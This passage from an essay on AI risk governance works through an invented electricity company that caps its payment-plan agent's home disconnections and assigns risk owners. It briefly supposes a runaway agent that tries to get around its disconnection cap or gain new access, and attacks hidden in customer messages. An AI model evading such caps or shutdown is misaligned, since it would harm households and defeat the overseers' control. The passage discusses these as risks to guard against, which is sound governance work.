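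There are also practical reasons to keep the accounts partly separate. Leone de Castris observes that the methods for making a product work as intended may differ from those for preventing harm to people. A company can measure discrimination in its past decisions and savings in its financial records, but for an unprecedented disaster it has to rely on scenarios and tests. Compensation can partly make up for a lost job or a failed project, but not for the end of a society. The person in charge of savings also has a reason to play down the risks of harm to people and catastrophe, so someone else should be responsible for those.

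Even a complete merger of "ethics" and "safety" would leave out some questions about power, legitimacy and justice for victims, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept are often not about reducing harm. A company can reasonably use the same facts, tests and incident reports for all three accounts while applying different rules for what it will accept under each.

### An illustrative design for an AI agent

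This invented example shows one possible design. An electricity company supplies 800,000 homes and wants an AI agent to arrange payment plans for customers in debt. The agent could also cut off homes remotely, through their smart meters. The company applies three rules in order:

1. **Rights set limits.** A person must check whether anyone in a home depends on electrical medical equipment before the company disconnects it. The agent may not offer worse payment plans because of a customer's ethnic origin. No saving can justify an exception.
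2. **Catastrophe has its own ceiling.** A separate device, which the agent can't change, blocks more than ten disconnections an hour. Engineers check the device every day, so a runaway agent could cut off at most 10 × 24 = 240 homes before someone noticed. The agent has no access to the controls of the power grid.
3. **Value decides what remains.** The company chooses the most valuable option that satisfies the first two rules.

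The ceiling limits the size of the disaster, so the company doesn't have to estimate its probability. But it works only for routes that the engineers have thought of, and only if the device itself is secure. The table compares four ways to use the agent, with the expected gain after costs.

| Option | Gain per year | Within the rights limits? | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only drafts replies, and staff make every decision | €1 million | Yes | Yes |
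| The agent sets payment plans, staff check each disconnection, and the cap applies | €2.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| As above, but without the cap | €3 million | Yes | No |
| The agent disconnects homes without a check by staff, and the cap applies | €4 million | No | Yes |

A company that considered only its own gain would choose the last option. Under the three rules, it chooses the second and gives up €1.5 million a year in gains. Even if the last option brought in €40 million, the rules would exclude it.

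The company then fills in a risk register. The loss in the last row falls under the wider value-loss account, because a company whose staff can't work without the agent can no longer choose to stop using it.

| Risk | Owner | Acceptance criterion | Stopping rule | Who bears the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights: the company cuts off someone who depends on medical equipment | Head of customer protection | A person checks every case first | After one wrongful disconnection, the agent stops requesting them until staff find the cause | The household, which keeps its full legal claim |
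| Rights: payment plans are worse for an ethnic minority | Head of customer protection | Monthly tests find no unjustified difference | Staff take over payment plans until the company corrects the difference | Customers, most of whom would never notice |
| Catastrophe: the agent cuts off homes on a large scale | Chief grid engineer, who can switch off the agent without asking anyone | No known route to more than 240 homes a day | The engineer switches off the agent if it tries to get around the cap or gains new access | Residents, hospitals and businesses; the company can pay only what it is worth |
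| Value: the project loses money | Operations director | Expected gain is positive, and no yearly loss is likely to exceed €500,000 | The project ends if losses pass €500,000 | Shareholders |
| Value: staff forget how to do the work | Head of training | Staff can run all accounts for a week without the agent | If staff fail a yearly drill, the company uses the agent for less until they pass | Customers and the company |

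One team keeps a shared record of the agent's access, test results and incidents, and reports each new fault to every owner it may concern. The team can use the repository's 24 subdomains to check for missing entries. When the agent's supplier releases a more powerful model, all the owners review their entries, as Barrett and colleagues would advise.

In the first three rows, the people who bear the residual risk are not those who accept it. The company could ask a regulator or a consumer group to agree to the criteria before launch, but nothing in the register requires this.

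### Where the register still forces a choice

**A strict rule can lead to more violations.** Suppose the company disconnects 20,000 homes a year. With the agent's help, staff wrongly cut off two homes a year where someone needs medical equipment. Without it, they miss more entries in the medical records and wrongly cut off five. The stopping rule suspends the agent after a single wrongful disconnection, which returns the company to the more dangerous method. The rule could instead let the company keep using the agent as long as staff make fewer of these mistakes with it than without it. Money would still play no part in the decision, but the company would be accepting some violations to prevent others.

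**The limits can conflict.** The chief grid engineer wants to keep every customer conversation for two years to help trace any attack on the agent. The head of customer protection wants to delete them after 30 days because they contain details of people's debts and illnesses. Both rules rank above profit, but neither ranks above the other. Logging the agent's actions without the customers' words would reduce the conflict, though an attack might be hidden in those words.

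**Someone has to choose the ceiling.** The company's 20,000 disconnections amount to 80 on each of 250 working days, or ten an hour in an eight-hour day. The ceiling comes from this workload, not from a principle about how many homes are too many. A ceiling of five an hour would halve the worst case to 120 homes, but staff would have to do half the disconnections by other means. The company can't let profit override the ceiling once it is in place, but it considered cost when it set the number.

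**A cap that is safe for one company may be unsafe for a country.** If 100 suppliers used the same agent with the same cap, one fault could cut off 24,000 homes in a day without any company exceeding its cap. A supplier can't record this risk accurately in its register without knowing what the others use. A regulator could collect this information and set a national limit, but it would then have to decide which suppliers must lower their caps and who pays for the extra staff.
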